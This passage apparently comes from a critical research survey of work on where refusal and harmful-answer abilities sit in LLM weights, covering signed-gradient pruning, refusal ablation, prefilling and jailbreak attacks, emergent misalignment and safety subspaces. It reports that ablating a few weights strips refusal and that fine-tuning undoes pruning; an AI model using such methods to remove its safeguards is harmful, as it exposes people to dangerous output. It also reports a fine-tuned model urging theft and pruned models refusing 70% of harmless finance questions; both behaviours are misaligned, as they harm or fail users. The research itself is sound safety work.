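Wei and colleagues ranked weights by the size of W · ∂L/∂W and ignored its sign. Orgad and colleagues keep the sign:

signed score = W · ∂L/∂W

Here L is the loss on a harmful answer. Setting a weight to zero changes L by roughly the negative of the weight's score, so weights with negative scores help produce the answer and weights with positive scores make it less likely.

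Suppose two weights both equal 0.4, and the slope of the loss is −0.05 for the first and 0.05 for the second. Their signed scores are −0.02 and 0.02. Zeroing the first makes the harmful answer less likely, and zeroing the second makes it more likely by about the same factor. The unsigned score is 0.02 for both, so an unsigned search would remove them together, and their effects would roughly cancel.

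An aligned model probably has many weights of the second kind, because safety training taught it to refuse rather than give such answers. The researchers checked this by removing the weights with the highest positive scores. Llama's refusal rate on harmful requests fell from 85% to 6%, and the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model's from 100% to 4%. Wei and colleagues' method removes about 2,600 times as many weights to achieve a similar effect.

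To find the weights that help produce harmful answers, the researchers needed such answers from models that normally refuse, so they disabled refusal in each model and recorded its answers to 412 AdvBench requests. They then made a second list, of weights that matter for ordinary instructions, and removed those weights from the first list, as Wei and colleagues had done. They used the unsigned score for the second list because they wanted to protect any weight with a large influence on ordinary tasks, in either direction.

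### How far harmful answers fell

The test requests came from a different collection, HEx-PHI, and covered adult content, hate speech, malware, physical harm and privacy violations. A StrongREJECT classifier graded the answers from 0 to 1. The intact models refuse most of these requests, so the researchers tested them under attack. One attack, prefilling, starts the model's answer with a few compliant words and lets it continue.

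| Aligned model | Harmfulness under prefilling | Trivia accuracy | Average of other benchmarks | WikiText-2 perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.55 → 0.04 | 68% → 64% | 63% → 58% | 6.8 → 7.1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.17 → 0.00 | 69% → 65% | 66% → 62% | 5.2 → 5.6 |

The models lost four or five points of accuracy, and instruction following declined the most of their general abilities. This loss is small compared with the damage from zeroing a super weight.

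Other attacks also worked less well on the pruned models, though by very different amounts:

| Attack | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-14B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translated requests with a jailbreak prompt | 0.238 → 0.001 | 0.150 → 0.001 | 0.337 → 0.002 |
| Many examples of compliance in the prompt | 0.425 → 0.239 | 0.286 → 0.021 | 0.240 → 0.013 |
| Fine-tuning on harmless data | 0.300 → 0.036 | 0.204 → 0.083 | 0.224 → 0.153 |

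The hardest test combined prefilling with removing refusal. Pruning then lowered Llama's score only from 0.67 to 0.35. The pruned 14-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 0.13, but the 32-billion-parameter one still scored 0.46. On a separate part of AdvBench, the best settings had reduced harmfulness under the same combined attack by 82 to 95% in the three models, while lowering trivia accuracy by no more than five points. The difference suggests that some of the effect is specific to requests like those used to find the weights, although the settings weren't identical in the two tests.

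Pruning also made the models too cautious. Orgad and colleagues wrote harmless questions about personal finance, where models learn to refuse some requests, such as those about insider trading. The pruned Llama model refused 70.1% of the harmless questions, up from 2.3% before pruning. The Qwen models still answered nearly all of them, but the smaller one now apologised first in 73.0% of cases and the larger one in 45.9%. Standard benchmarks contain few questions of this kind, so a model's benchmark accuracy can fall only slightly even when the model becomes much less useful near the topics it refuses.

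### Are these weights special?

The researchers also removed random sets of weights that matched the selected weights in number, size and location among the matrices. As expected when so few weights are removed, neither harmfulness nor general ability changed noticeably.

Removing the next-ranked weights was a harder test, because those weights had also scored highly. It reduced harmfulness, but always by less than removing the top-ranked ones. The gap was small with prefilling alone and much larger once refusal was also removed, particularly in the Qwen models. In Llama, removing the next-ranked weights also damaged instruction following more than removing the top-ranked ones did. The ranking is therefore informative, but no sharp boundary separates the weights that harmful answers depend on from the rest.

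As a third control, Orgad and colleagues tested whether any ability could be removed this way. They scored weights on correct answers to 1,000 trivia questions and pruned those instead. In all three models, the ability to write harmful answers fell roughly in proportion to factual accuracy. They conclude that factual knowledge is not separable and that harmful generation is unusual in being separable.

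This comparison is somewhat uneven because StrongREJECT gives specific answers higher scores, and a model that has forgotten facts will give less specific ones. The harmfulness score would therefore fall even if the weights that store facts did nothing else. A control behaviour that needs no factual knowledge would have better tested whether the weights for facts are separate.

A missing control behaviour can cause the opposite problem, making a function look more separable than it is. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, used pruning on factual sycophancy, the tendency to go along with a user's false belief. After they removed a tiny set of weights, the models deferred less to users and their benchmark scores stayed largely intact, so sycophancy passed the usual test for separability. The pruned models had also become less willing to accept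 corrections from reliable sources, a useful ability that the benchmarks didn't measure. Removing the weights for harmful answers could likewise damage abilities that weren't tested, and the finance questions already show one such side effect.

### One set of weights for many kinds of harm

To test whether a model has separate weights for different kinds of harm, such as writing malware and writing hate speech, Orgad and colleagues used requests from one category to find weights, pruned them, and tested the model on another category. They left out requests that belonged to both categories, such as one for malware that steals personal information.

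Pruning the weights identified from any single category of harmful answers substantially reduced harmful answers in all the others. The weights for different harmful categories also consistently overlapped more with each other than with the weights for trivia answers, with which they had almost no overlap. Orgad and colleagues take these results as evidence of a unified mechanism for harmful content.

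The behavioural transfer is convincing, but it could have more than one cause. Pruning makes these models refuse more, and a general increase in refusals would transfer between categories even if the abilities to write malware and hate speech had nothing in common. The harmful answers also all comply with requests that the model would normally decline, so the weights may serve that kind of compliance rather than a concept of harm. The refusals of harmless financial questions fit the compliance explanation at least as well as they fit a concept of harm.

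"The weights for harmful answers" should also not be taken as a unique set, because editing either of two nearly separate sets of weights can change the same behaviour. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Resisting Harmful Instructions through Training-Free Weight Editing*, tried to keep models honest when they were told to lie. They compared the set difference with their own rule, which scores each weight by its size and by how much more active its input is when the model is asked for a false answer. The two rules chose almost entirely different weights, with a Jaccard index of at most 0.04. Across five models, the share of honest answers rose from 63.0% to 76.6% with the set difference and to 84.9% with the new rule.

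### Base models and aligned models

Orgad and colleagues argue that alignment training gathers the ability to write harmful answers into a small set of weights, an effect they call compression. They measured how far pruning could reduce harmfulness before trivia accuracy fell by more than five points. The last column of the table gives the same measure with refusal also removed, which shows whether pruning damaged the ability to write the answer or only made the model refuse more. The researchers ran that test only on models trained to follow instructions.

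| Model | Reduction under prefilling | Reduction with refusal also removed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 47.5% | |
| Llama-3.1-8B, aligned | 92.2% | 82.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, base | 93.5% | |
| Qwen2.5-14B, aligned | 96.3% | 95.2% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, base | 93.4% | |
| Qwen2.5-32B, aligned | 94.0% | 90.8% |
| Mistral-7B, base | 18.3% | |
| Mistral-7B, instruction-tuned | 65.5% | 12.2% |

The Llama result supports the argument well, but the Qwen result hardly does, because the Qwen base models were almost as separable as the aligned ones. The paper nevertheless describes the aligned versions as substantially better in every family. Orgad and colleagues point out that the Qwen base models already refused 40 to 48% of the requests under prefilling, so their pretraining data probably contained examples of refusal. If so, they aren't clean examples of models without alignment. The percentage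 reductions also start from different levels. Harmfulness under prefilling was 0.59 in the smaller Qwen base model and only 0.17 in its aligned version, which left much less to reduce.

The instruction-following version of Mistral had no explicit safety training. Pruning it seemed to work under prefilling, but also raised its refusals from 40% to 83%. Most of the benefit disappeared once the researchers removed refusal, so pruning had mainly strengthened refusal in this model.

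The researchers could follow the change within one model, OLMo-3-7B, because its developers published checkpoints from each stage of training. After pretraining, the model goes through supervised fine-tuning on example answers, then direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains it to prefer the better of two answers, and finally reinforcement learning.

| OLMo-3-7B checkpoint | Reduction under prefilling | Reduction with refusal also removed |
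|---|---|---|
| Base | 37.1% | |
| After training on long texts | 70.4% | |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 82.4% | 38.5% |
| After preference optimization | 98.0% | 83.1% |
| After reinforcement learning | 99.1% | 72.8% |

After supervised fine-tuning, most of the separability depended on refusal. Preference optimization more than doubled the reduction that remained without refusal. The apparent decline in the last row is probably unimportant, because when accuracy was allowed to fall by ten points, the last two checkpoints reached 94.1% and 95.6%, while the supervised checkpoint stayed at 38.5%.

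Orgad and colleagues suggest that alignment happens in two steps: the model first learns to refuse, and its weights for harmful answers become separate later. They leave open whether preference optimization causes the second step. Preference optimization came later in training, when the model had also seen more data, and only one model family has been tested this way. Continuing supervised fine-tuning for the same number of steps instead could show whether the additional training alone explains the separation.

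Separation also seems to depend on model size. Among the aligned Qwen2.5 models, harmful answers could not be separated from general ability at 1.5 billion parameters, and at 7 billion they could be separated only with a significant loss of that ability. Separation was best at 14 and 32 billion.

### Refusing and answering

In neuroscience, the standard evidence that two functions are separate is a double dissociation. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) defines it as damage to one region that impairs one function and spares another, together with damage to a second region that does the reverse. Orgad and colleagues report a double dissociation between refusing harmful requests and answering them:

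| Model and weights removed | Harmfulness | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, intact | 0.55 (prefilled) | 85% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, harmful-answer weights | 0.04 (prefilled) | 99% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, refusal weights | 0.73 | 6% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, intact | 0.17 (prefilled) | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, harmful-answer weights | 0.00 (prefilled) | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, refusal weights | 0.78 | 4% |

(The refusal rates are all without prefilling.)

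The pattern in this table doesn't quite establish two mechanisms, because a single control that shifted the balance between answering and refusing would also produce it. A model that stops refusing will usually answer, and one that is less able to answer will often refuse. The better evidence is the test in which the researchers removed refusal and then also pruned the weights for harmful answers. If there were only one control, removing refusal should have made the pruning ineffective. Harmfulness still fell by about half in Llama, so pruning must have impaired something besides the choice between answering and refusing.

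Orgad and colleagues also tested whether each mechanism sits in a few neighbouring layers. They removed the weights that Wei and colleagues' method selects for refusal, but only within a continuous stretch of blocks. Removing them from five to seven blocks, or 11 to 16% of a model, had as much effect as removing the full set. But for harmful answers, the shortest stretch that matched the full effect in Llama was half of the model, and in the two Qwen models even half was not enough.

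They conclude that refusal works like a gate at one point in the network, while the ability to write harmful answers is spread across many layers. But the two sets differ greatly in size. Wei and colleagues' method takes the same share of weights from every row, so a stretch covering 11 to 16% of the blocks still contains hundreds of times more refusal weights than the whole smaller set that Orgad and colleagues found for refusal. Removing so many weights from a few blocks could stop a signal that passes through them, even if other layers also contribute to refusal. Comparing sets of equal size would be fairer. The search does show that a part can contain a tiny share of the weights and still extend through half the network or more.

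### Recognising and explaining harm

The pruned models could still tell harmful requests from harmless ones and explain what was wrong with the harmful ones, but they usually refused to. The researchers therefore had to start the answers for them, which is called prefilling, to see what abilities were left. Without prefilling, Llama declined every request for an explanation, up from 50%, and the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model declined 99%, up from 1%.

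| Ability, with answers prefilled | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of explanations (1 to 5) | 4.6 → 4.2 | 5.0 → 3.9 |
| Harmful requests labelled harmful | 99% → 100% | 99% → 90% |
| Harmless requests labelled harmful | 2% → 32% | 0% → 8% |

Detection and explanation survived far better than harmful generation did, so a model can still recognize and explain much of what is harmful when it can't write a harmful answer. Orgad and colleagues are generous, though, in describing both abilities as nearly fully preserved, since Llama now flagged about a third of the harmless requests as harmful and Qwen's explanations lost more than a quarter of the available range.

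Removing refusal also damaged understanding. When the researchers applied Wei and colleagues' method to the Qwen model, its explanations stayed fluent but their quality fell from 5.0 to 2.4. When they asked why a request about distributing pirated software was harmful, the model generated the objection that "pirate software" might mean games about pirates. Either the weights for refusal also contribute to reasoning about harm, or some of the many other weights that this method removes do.

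Detection could be removed on its own in Qwen but not in Llama, where every attempt to remove it also ruined trivia answers and fluency. This difference is a reason not to generalize from two models about where these abilities sit.

Like the harmfulness and refusal directions, other evidence separates recognising harm from refusing. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained classifiers on the activations of aligned models and applied them unchanged to fine-tuned versions. The classifiers still detected harmfulness as refusals weakened. At the last token of the chat template, however, the classifiers' outputs changed early in fine-tuning, before the models began to comply more often. Zhao and colleagues had found that activations at this position group by refusal rather than by harm.

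The sets of weights for generating, refusing, detecting and explaining had Jaccard indices below 0.033, which Orgad and colleagues take as confirmation that the mechanisms are largely separate. On its own this is weak evidence, because Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues found an overlap just as low between two sets that both reduced lying. Different weights therefore don't have to mean different mechanisms. The effects of removing the weights are more informative than the overlap between the sets.

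### What fine-tuning brings back

Pruning does not erase the knowledge behind a harmful answer. When Orgad and colleagues fine-tuned the pruned models on a small number of harmful examples, the models regained part of their ability to give such answers. A language model rated each answer's usefulness to a malicious user from 1 to 10. The intact models, after the same fine-tuning and with their answers prefilled, had a median score of 9. The pruned models received many more scores between 1 and 4, often for answers that had the right headings and vocabulary but little content.

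StrongREJECT often missed this difference. When asked for a poem praising genocide during the Second World War, the intact model wrote one and the pruned model condemned the genocide, yet the pruned model's answer scored higher, 0.47 against 0.36. Such grading errors would make the recovery look more complete than it was.

Orgad and colleagues describe the weights as necessary but not sufficient for harmful answers, since producing an answer also takes knowledge and language skills that lie elsewhere in the model. "Necessary" needs qualifying, because the pruned model still gave some harmful answers under the strongest attack, and retraining restored more of the ability. Like OLMo-1B's super weight, these weights are necessary only while the model's other weights stay as they are. The researchers present pruning as a way to study models, not as a defence for developers to deploy. It would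 offer limited protection for a model with public weights, because anyone able to fine-tune the model could partly undo it.

### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning a model on harmful examples from one narrow subject can make it behave badly on unrelated subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment. Orgad and colleagues describe a Qwen model fine-tuned on bad medical advice. When a user wrote that she was fed up with her husband, the model suggested stealing from him to gain leverage.

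If different kinds of misconduct depend on the same weights, training that strengthens one kind should strengthen the others too. To test this, the researchers used separate training sets of bad medical advice, dangerous advice about extreme sports, and risky financial advice. They used 1,000 examples from each set to find the weights that supported the bad advice, zeroed those weights, and fine-tuned the pruned model on the other 5,000. They then asked it open-ended questions and counted an answer as emergent misalignment only if it was coherent, badly misaligned and outside the subject of the training data.

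Pruning substantially reduced such answers. It usually worked about as well when the weights were chosen using examples from a different subject than the fine-tuning data, while removing random weights did not help. After pruning, the model fine-tuned on bad medical advice suggested couples therapy instead of theft. General ability mostly survived, although pruning with the sports examples noticeably lowered the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model's coding scores.

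The pruned models improved because pruning limited how far the bad advice spread, not because they failed to learn it. The researchers checked this by testing the models on the same 1,000 prompts used to find the weights. The pruned models gave bad advice within the subject about as readily as the unpruned ones.

However, the weights involved are not the ones for harmful answers. When Orgad and colleagues removed the harmful-answer weights before the same fine-tuning, emergent misalignment fell only occasionally, and by much less. This weakens the claim, in the abstract that ICML lists for *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content Using a Distinct, Unified Mechanism*, that the compression of harmful abilities explains emergent misalignment. The experiments support a mechanism shared by the three kinds of bad advice and one shared by the categories of harmful requests, but they give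 little evidence that the two are the same.

*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) found similar sharing among attention heads. It ranked the heads in several separately fine-tuned models, and three of the top five were in the same positions in every model.

It is less clear how common emergent misalignment is. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, and reports that it was concentrated in DeepSeek and Qwen models with more than 200 billion parameters. Orgad and colleagues studied far smaller models, so the choice of training examples and the definition of misalignment probably matter a great deal. In most cases, stopping the fine-tuning early avoided the problem while keeping over 90% of the performance on the intended task. A developer who can do that may not need to find the responsible weights.

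## Whether safety can be separated from general ability

A model can stop refusing after researchers ablate a single direction, about 0.1% of its neurons or a few percent of its weights. It is tempting to conclude that safety resided in the part they removed. The argument has three steps:

1. Removing a small part of the model ends its refusals.
2. Removing that part leaves the model's other abilities mostly intact.
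3. Therefore, safety resides in that part.

Li and colleagues searched for safety-critical weights with ten different sets of prompts. They set similar requirements for a "safety region". Changing the region must change how safely the model behaves without affecting unrelated abilities, and searches with different harmful prompts must lead to the same region. They write that earlier studies had mostly checked the effects on safety and on other abilities, but not whether different prompts led to the same region.

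There is good evidence that removing a small part of a model can end refusal, though some of the answers counted as compliance were evasive or garbled. But a part can control refusal without producing it. *Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations* (2026) reports that amplifying the features that suppress a model's safety features was enough to flip refusals. It would be odd to say that refusal is located in these suppressors, since they work against it. Restoring any single safety feature rarely brought refusal back, which suggests that refusal depends on many features together.

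### Looking for a safety subspace

Whether other abilities seem to stay intact depends on which ones researchers test. The Llama model that Orgad and colleagues pruned kept most of its benchmark accuracy but refused 70% of harmless questions about finance. In *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) looked for a subspace, meaning all the mixtures of some chosen directions, that serves only safety.

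They used the base and aligned versions of Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-2-7B and three Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. Subtracting the base weights from the aligned weights gives the alignment update:

alignment update = W_aligned − W_base

The researchers split each matrix's update into rank-one matrices, and the output directions of the largest ones defined the candidate safety subspace. They then fine-tuned the aligned model on a new task and split the resulting update Δ into a part inside the subspace and a part outside it:

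Δ = PΔ + (I − P)Δ

Here P projects onto the subspace. If the subspace were specific to safety, the part inside it would matter a lot for harmful training and very little for useful training.

The useful training data were 20,000 mathematics problems, and the harmful data were 4,000 unsafe answers from BeaverTails. The team measured usefulness by accuracy on GSM8K, and harmfulness by having a language model grade answers to AdvBench requests from 1 to 5.

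The subspace contained no more of the harmful update than of the useful one. For both updates, the share of the squared size inside the subspace grew in proportion to the number of directions, as it did for random subspaces. But the effects on behaviour differed from those of random subspaces. The table shows what happened when the researchers kept only the part of an update along half of the directions, either the main half or a random half.

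| Model | GSM8K, before → after full fine-tuning | Main half | Random half | Harmfulness, before → after full fine-tuning | Main half | Random half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 13% → 36% | 25% | 23% | 2.80 → 4.07 | 3.51 | 3.37 |
| Llama-2-7B | 20% → 30% | 26% | 25% | 1.74 → 3.41 | 2.61 | 2.09 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 47% → 61% | 55% | 53% | 1.55 → 2.09 | 1.92 | 1.78 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 61% → 72% | 65% | 64% | 1.47 → 2.16 | 1.81 | 1.62 |
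| Qwen2.5-7B | 74% → 81% | 76% | 74% | 1.30 → 2.12 | 1.66 | 1.53 |

In every model, the main half affected both mathematics and harmfulness more than the random half did. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that changes along these directions have large effects, whether useful or harmful.

They describe the two effects as equal, but their results don't quite show that. As a share of the full effect of fine-tuning, the advantage over a random half was larger for harmfulness than for mathematics in four of the five models, averaging 22% and 14% respectively. The gaps in mathematics are only one or two points, so some of them could be due to chance. The alignment directions may therefore matter somewhat more for safety than for mathematics, but nothing in these results suggests that they affect only safety.

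In a more realistic test, a fifth of the fine-tuning examples were harmful and the rest were mathematics. The team used projection to remove the part of the update that lay along the main alignment directions. Harmfulness fell, but accuracy in mathematics fell too, and faster than when they removed random directions. (The scores in the paper's table for this experiment rise with the number of directions, as if the team had kept those directions instead of removing them, so the result depends on the description in the text.) Two of the Qwen models kept their MMLU accuracy and refused few harmless prompts throughout, so the projections hadn't caused general damage to them. Restricting the projection to one layer at a time didn't separate safety from mathematics either.

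### Overlap between updates and between activations

A safety subspace could still exist somewhere other than along the main alignment directions. Ponkshe and colleagues therefore compared the main directions of different updates with each other:

overlap = (sum of squared cosines between each direction in one set and each in the other) / (number of directions in the smaller set)

The directions within each set are perpendicular, so the overlap runs from 0 for perpendicular subspaces to 1 when one subspace contains the other. Alignment and harmful fine-tuning change safety in opposite ways, so if safety had its own subspace, their updates should overlap the most. But the useful and harmful updates overlapped the most, and the overlap between alignment and harmful fine-tuning was not the highest in any layer of any model.

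The useful and harmful updates may look alike partly because they started from the same aligned model and used the same training settings. The researchers also did their own safety training, using only the safe answers in BeaverTails. This time the useful update overlapped most with the safety update, which a shared starting point can't explain. But the training lowered Llama-2-7B's harmfulness score only from 4.27 to 3.54, while Meta's aligned version scores 1.74, so the resulting update is weak evidence of where safety resides. Llama-3.2-1B showed the same entanglement after safety training with preference optimization.

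In the last experiment, the team ran 5,000 mathematics prompts and two sets of 5,000 harmful prompts through the models and found the main directions of the activations for each set. The directions for mathematics overlapped with those for harmful prompts more than expected by chance, and sometimes more than the directions for the two harmful sets overlapped with each other.

This doesn't rule out a refusal direction, because two groups can vary along the same directions and still be easy to tell apart. Suppose harmful prompts give the activations (10, 1) and (−10, 1), and harmless ones give (10, −1) and (−10, −1). Both groups vary mainly along the first axis, so the overlap between their main directions is 1. But the second number separates the groups perfectly, and subtracting one group's average from the other's gives a direction along that second axis.

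Ponkshe and colleagues say their results are compatible with steering along a refusal direction. They think such steering shows that a direction controls refusal in one model at particular layers. They reject the stronger claim that a stable subspace encodes only safety and still does so after further training. Several defences against harmful fine-tuning depend on that claim.

Two other papers report separate subspaces. *DeepSight* (2026) scores models on how distinctly their activations separate safe from unsafe behaviour. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct scores 952 and InternLM3-8B scores 285, and the paper links the higher score to better resistance to attacks. But this separation shows only that the activations predict whether behaviour is safe or unsafe. The two models also differ in size and training, and either could explain the difference in resistance.

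*SafeAnchor* (2026) looks for a safety subspace among the weights that LoRA trains. It measures how sensitive 500 example answers are to changes in those weights, and finds that a few directions account for 90% of the total sensitivity. This doesn't show that those directions serve only safety, especially since the examples include helpful answers to harmless prompts. A simpler explanation, suggested by Ponkshe and colleagues' results, is that some directions have large effects on almost any task.

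### Many small sets can each be enough

Even if removing a part ends refusal and harms nothing else, safety may not reside there. For example, a network might have 1,000 units, ten of which respond to harmful prompts. Each of the ten adds 1 to a total, and the network refuses when the total exceeds 7.5. The other 990 units do everything else.

Removing units 1, 2 and 3 lowers the total to 7, which ends refusal and leaves all other abilities intact. Removing any other three of the ten units has the same effect, which makes 120 possible sets in all. A researcher who tested only the first set might wrongly conclude that refusal resides in those three units. The usual control, which removes three units chosen at random from the whole network, wouldn't reveal the mistake, because all three would be among the ten only about once in 1.4 million tries.

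The threshold determines how many units a researcher has to remove:

| Network refuses when the total exceeds | Units to remove to end refusal | Units that can produce refusal alone |
|---|---|---|
| 7.5 | any 3 of the 10 | any 8 of the 10 |
| 2.5 | any 8 of the 10 | any 3 of the 10 |

The same ten units act in both rows, so the size of the smallest effective set mostly reflects the margin by which the network refuses. Joshi and colleagues point out that, in general, an intervention can show that altering a part is one way to change a behaviour. To call that part *the* mechanism, a researcher also has to show that the behaviour needs it and that no alternative would do.

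Eswar and colleagues found something similar in language models. They made models refuse more by zeroing rows of the weight matrices, choosing rows that favoured a compliant opening such as "Sure" over a refusing one on harmful prompts. They ranked the rows with two attribution methods, which estimate how much each part of a network contributed to an output. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) traces contributions backwards through the network, layer by layer. Integrated gradients (IG) adds up the gradient as the input grows from zero to its actual value.

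The table shows refusal rates for harmful requests in the aligned Llama-3.1-8B. The random rows matched the LRP rows in number within each layer.

| Subject | LRP rows zeroed | IG rows zeroed | Random rows zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 82.4% | 84.4% | 27.4% |
| Crime | 90.8% | 83.8% | 26.4% |
| Adult content | 48.6% | 54.4% | 4.3% |
| Medical | 74.2% | 57.6% | 0.3% |
| Legal | 48.0% | 54.0% | 0.5% |

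Both methods worked, although they chose mostly different rows. In all four models tested, their top 1% of rows had a Jaccard index of only 3 to 6%, compared with 0.5% for random lists. (The paper takes this to mean that 3 to 6 of every 100 top rows are shared. For two lists of equal size, the index corresponds to about 6 to 11 of every 100.)

Eswar and colleagues conclude that refusal "lives in a redundant subspace". But they produced refusal by removing rows, so whatever generates the refusals must be in the rows that remain. The experiment shows that a model has many interchangeable parts that favour compliance over refusal, not many copies of refusal itself. It also leaves open whether the few shared rows account for most of the effect. *A Circuit, Not The Circuit* (2026) includes a test for this in Mamba-2, a language model that isn't a transformer. Two sets of heads with only 13 of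 254 in common had comparable effects on a behaviour unrelated to safety, so the researchers also ablated the shared heads and the remaining heads separately.

Making Llama refuse more requests about hate and crime also lowered its accuracy on GSM8K by 22 to 34 points from 51%, and it refused many more harmless test requests that were designed to look harmful. Making it refuse medical and legal requests required removing about 10% of the rows with LRP, after which the model could not solve any of the GSM8K problems.

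### Why agreement between searches isn't enough

If many sets can work, one remedy is to repeat the search and look for the parts that keep coming up. Li and colleagues did this with several methods besides the gradient-based one. Lists based on the Wanda score, which multiplies a weight's size by the typical size of its input, overlapped by 0.55 to 0.72, more than the gradient-based lists did. Lists of matrix rows and columns overlapped by 0.48 to 0.62. After the researchers subtracted the parts that ordinary tasks need, the overlap fell to 0.25 to 0.37 for the Wanda lists and 0.14 to 0.19 for the rows and columns. They couldn't reproduce a fourth method, which looks for a group of safety layers.

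A method can rank parts consistently without finding the right ones. It can keep returning the same parts because they are always very active, whatever the task. Eswar and colleagues' ranking by average activation was consistent but wrong. A version of Wanda for whole rows was even more consistent and had the same fault. Removing the rows it ranked least important raised perplexity to about 360,000, and in two of their five models, this did more damage than removing the rows it ranked most important. LRP gave the least consistent rankings of the methods compared, but removing its lowest-ranked rows raised perplexity only to 830.

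Low agreement doesn't show that refusal is spread across the whole model, either. In the invented network, the search can return 120 different sets, but they all come from the same ten units, which make up only 1% of the network. In Li and colleagues' results for Llama-2-7B-chat, ten lists that each held 1% of the weights had an overlap of 0.29, so together they can cover at most 2.8% of the weights. The researchers fixed the size of the lists in advance, so this doesn't prove that the remaining weights are irrelevant to refusal. But people who think safety has a location can reasonably reply that each search finds a different piece of one fairly small region.

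The number of alternative sets of neurons may also depend on the prompt. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) found that alternative sets were common when a model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident. If the same holds for refusal, the model may have fewer alternative sets for refusing flagrantly harmful requests than for refusing borderline ones.

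### Backup parts

A model can also have parts that begin to matter only after other parts are ablated. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues named this backup behaviour the Hydra effect in *The Hydra Effect* (2023), a study of how a seven-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind completes factual statements. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) distinguishes it from the case where several sets of parts can each explain what an intact model does.

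Researchers replaced the output of one attention layer with its output on other prompts, then measured how much each later layer contributed to the score of the model's top answer. After the replacement, a later attention layer often contributed more. Late MLP blocks, which normally lower the top answer's score, also lowered it less. For layers in the middle of the model, these two changes together restored about 70% of the lost score. So if one of these layers contributes 10 to the score, replacing its output might lower the score by only 3.

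A small effect from an ablation therefore doesn't show that a part is unimportant. It also becomes less clear what locating a behaviour means, since one part produces the behaviour in the intact model and another produces it after the ablation. The results also depend on the type of ablation. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* reports that setting neurons to zero and replacing their activations with those from other prompts led to completely different conclusions about the same neurons.

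Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, looked for backup behaviour in refusal. They used sparse autoencoders to break the activity of the aligned Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B into features. For each of 861 harmful prompts, they searched for features whose removal made the model answer. They found such features for about 33% of the prompts in Gemma and 70% in Llama. Removing the same number of randomly chosen active features made Gemma answer five prompts and Llama none.

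Many of the selected features were inactive on the prompts where removing them seemed to matter. When the researchers removed only the active features, successes fell from about 280 to 103 in Gemma and from about 600 to 372 in Llama. They conclude that the inactive features switch on when the active ones are removed, and restore the refusal.

The evidence that these features are true backups is weaker in Llama. Most of them switched on after the ablation, but about 97% of those did so at the special token that marks the beginning of the text. This token can't attend to anything after it, so its activity can't depend on whether the request is harmful. The features may have been responding to the disturbance caused by the ablation rather than detecting harm in place of the removed features. They could still affect refusal, because later tokens attend heavily to the first one.

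In Gemma, the features switched on at a wider range of tokens. When Prakash and colleagues forced them on and asked the model about the benefits of meditation, it called meditation "a serious and potentially harmful practice", and at higher strengths it refused to answer. This is evidence that the features play a role in refusal, at least in Gemma. The exact list of features is less certain, because two autoencoders trained on the same data from different random starting points share only about 30% of their features.

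### Do the findings conflict?

Ponkshe and colleagues found no subspace specific to safety, while other researchers found small sets of weights that affect refusals or harmful answers much more than general ability. Both can be right, because a set of weights can separate two functions that a subspace can't. Suppose that two updates each change one weight in a matrix with two inputs and two outputs:

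| | Input 1, active for mathematics | Input 2, active for harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| Output 1 | +1 from the useful update | +1 from the harmful update |
| Output 2 | 0 | 0 |

Both updates write only to output 1, so their overlap is 1 and projecting out that direction removes both. But undoing the single change from input 2 to output 1 removes only the harmful update. The projections that Ponkshe and colleagues used depend on where an update writes, but not on which inputs it responds to.

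Their best reply is that real models don't separate their inputs so neatly. Wei and colleagues' lists for refusal and for ordinary tasks overlap heavily, which supports this.

The studies also measure different kinds of safety. A model's harmfulness score can rise because it refuses less often or because it gives better answers. Ponkshe and colleagues didn't separate these two causes, but Orgad and colleagues did by first removing refusal and then pruning the weights that harmful answers depend on.

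Model size may explain part of the disagreement. Among the Qwen2.5 models, Orgad and colleagues could separate harmful answers cleanly from general ability only at 14 and 32 billion parameters. Ponkshe and colleagues tested no models larger than 7 billion parameters, so the two groups largely agree about models of the same size.

Finally, an ablation shows what a trained model depends on now, while Ponkshe and colleagues studied what further training changes. In the invented network, training could end refusals by raising the threshold from 7.5 to 10.5 without changing any of the ten units. An ablation study could correctly identify all ten and still not predict which weights the training would alter. Defenders of separability can say that the ablation result is still correct. Ponkshe and colleagues can reply that knowing a location is much less useful for protecting safety if training can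 bypass it.

Testing both methods on the same models would show how much of the disagreement remains. Researchers could project fine-tuning updates in a 14- or 32-billion-parameter model, where pruning separates harmful answers well, and check whether mathematical ability and harmfulness still increase and decrease together.

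## Training only selected weights

Ablation shows which weights a trained model depends on, but those aren't necessarily the best weights to train, even though a developer might expect changing them to have more effect than changing unimportant ones. Results so far are mixed. Training a few thousand of the largest weights in two OLMo models lowered their performance to the level of guessing, while training small sets of weights chosen for their effect on safety made other models refuse harmful requests far more often.

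### The largest weights in OLMo

Subramanian and colleagues set out to train only super weights. They started from a 2021 finding by Aghajanyan and colleagues that, on one task, training about 200 numbers along random directions achieved 90% of the performance of full fine-tuning. If random directions work, one might expect the most important weights to work at least as well.

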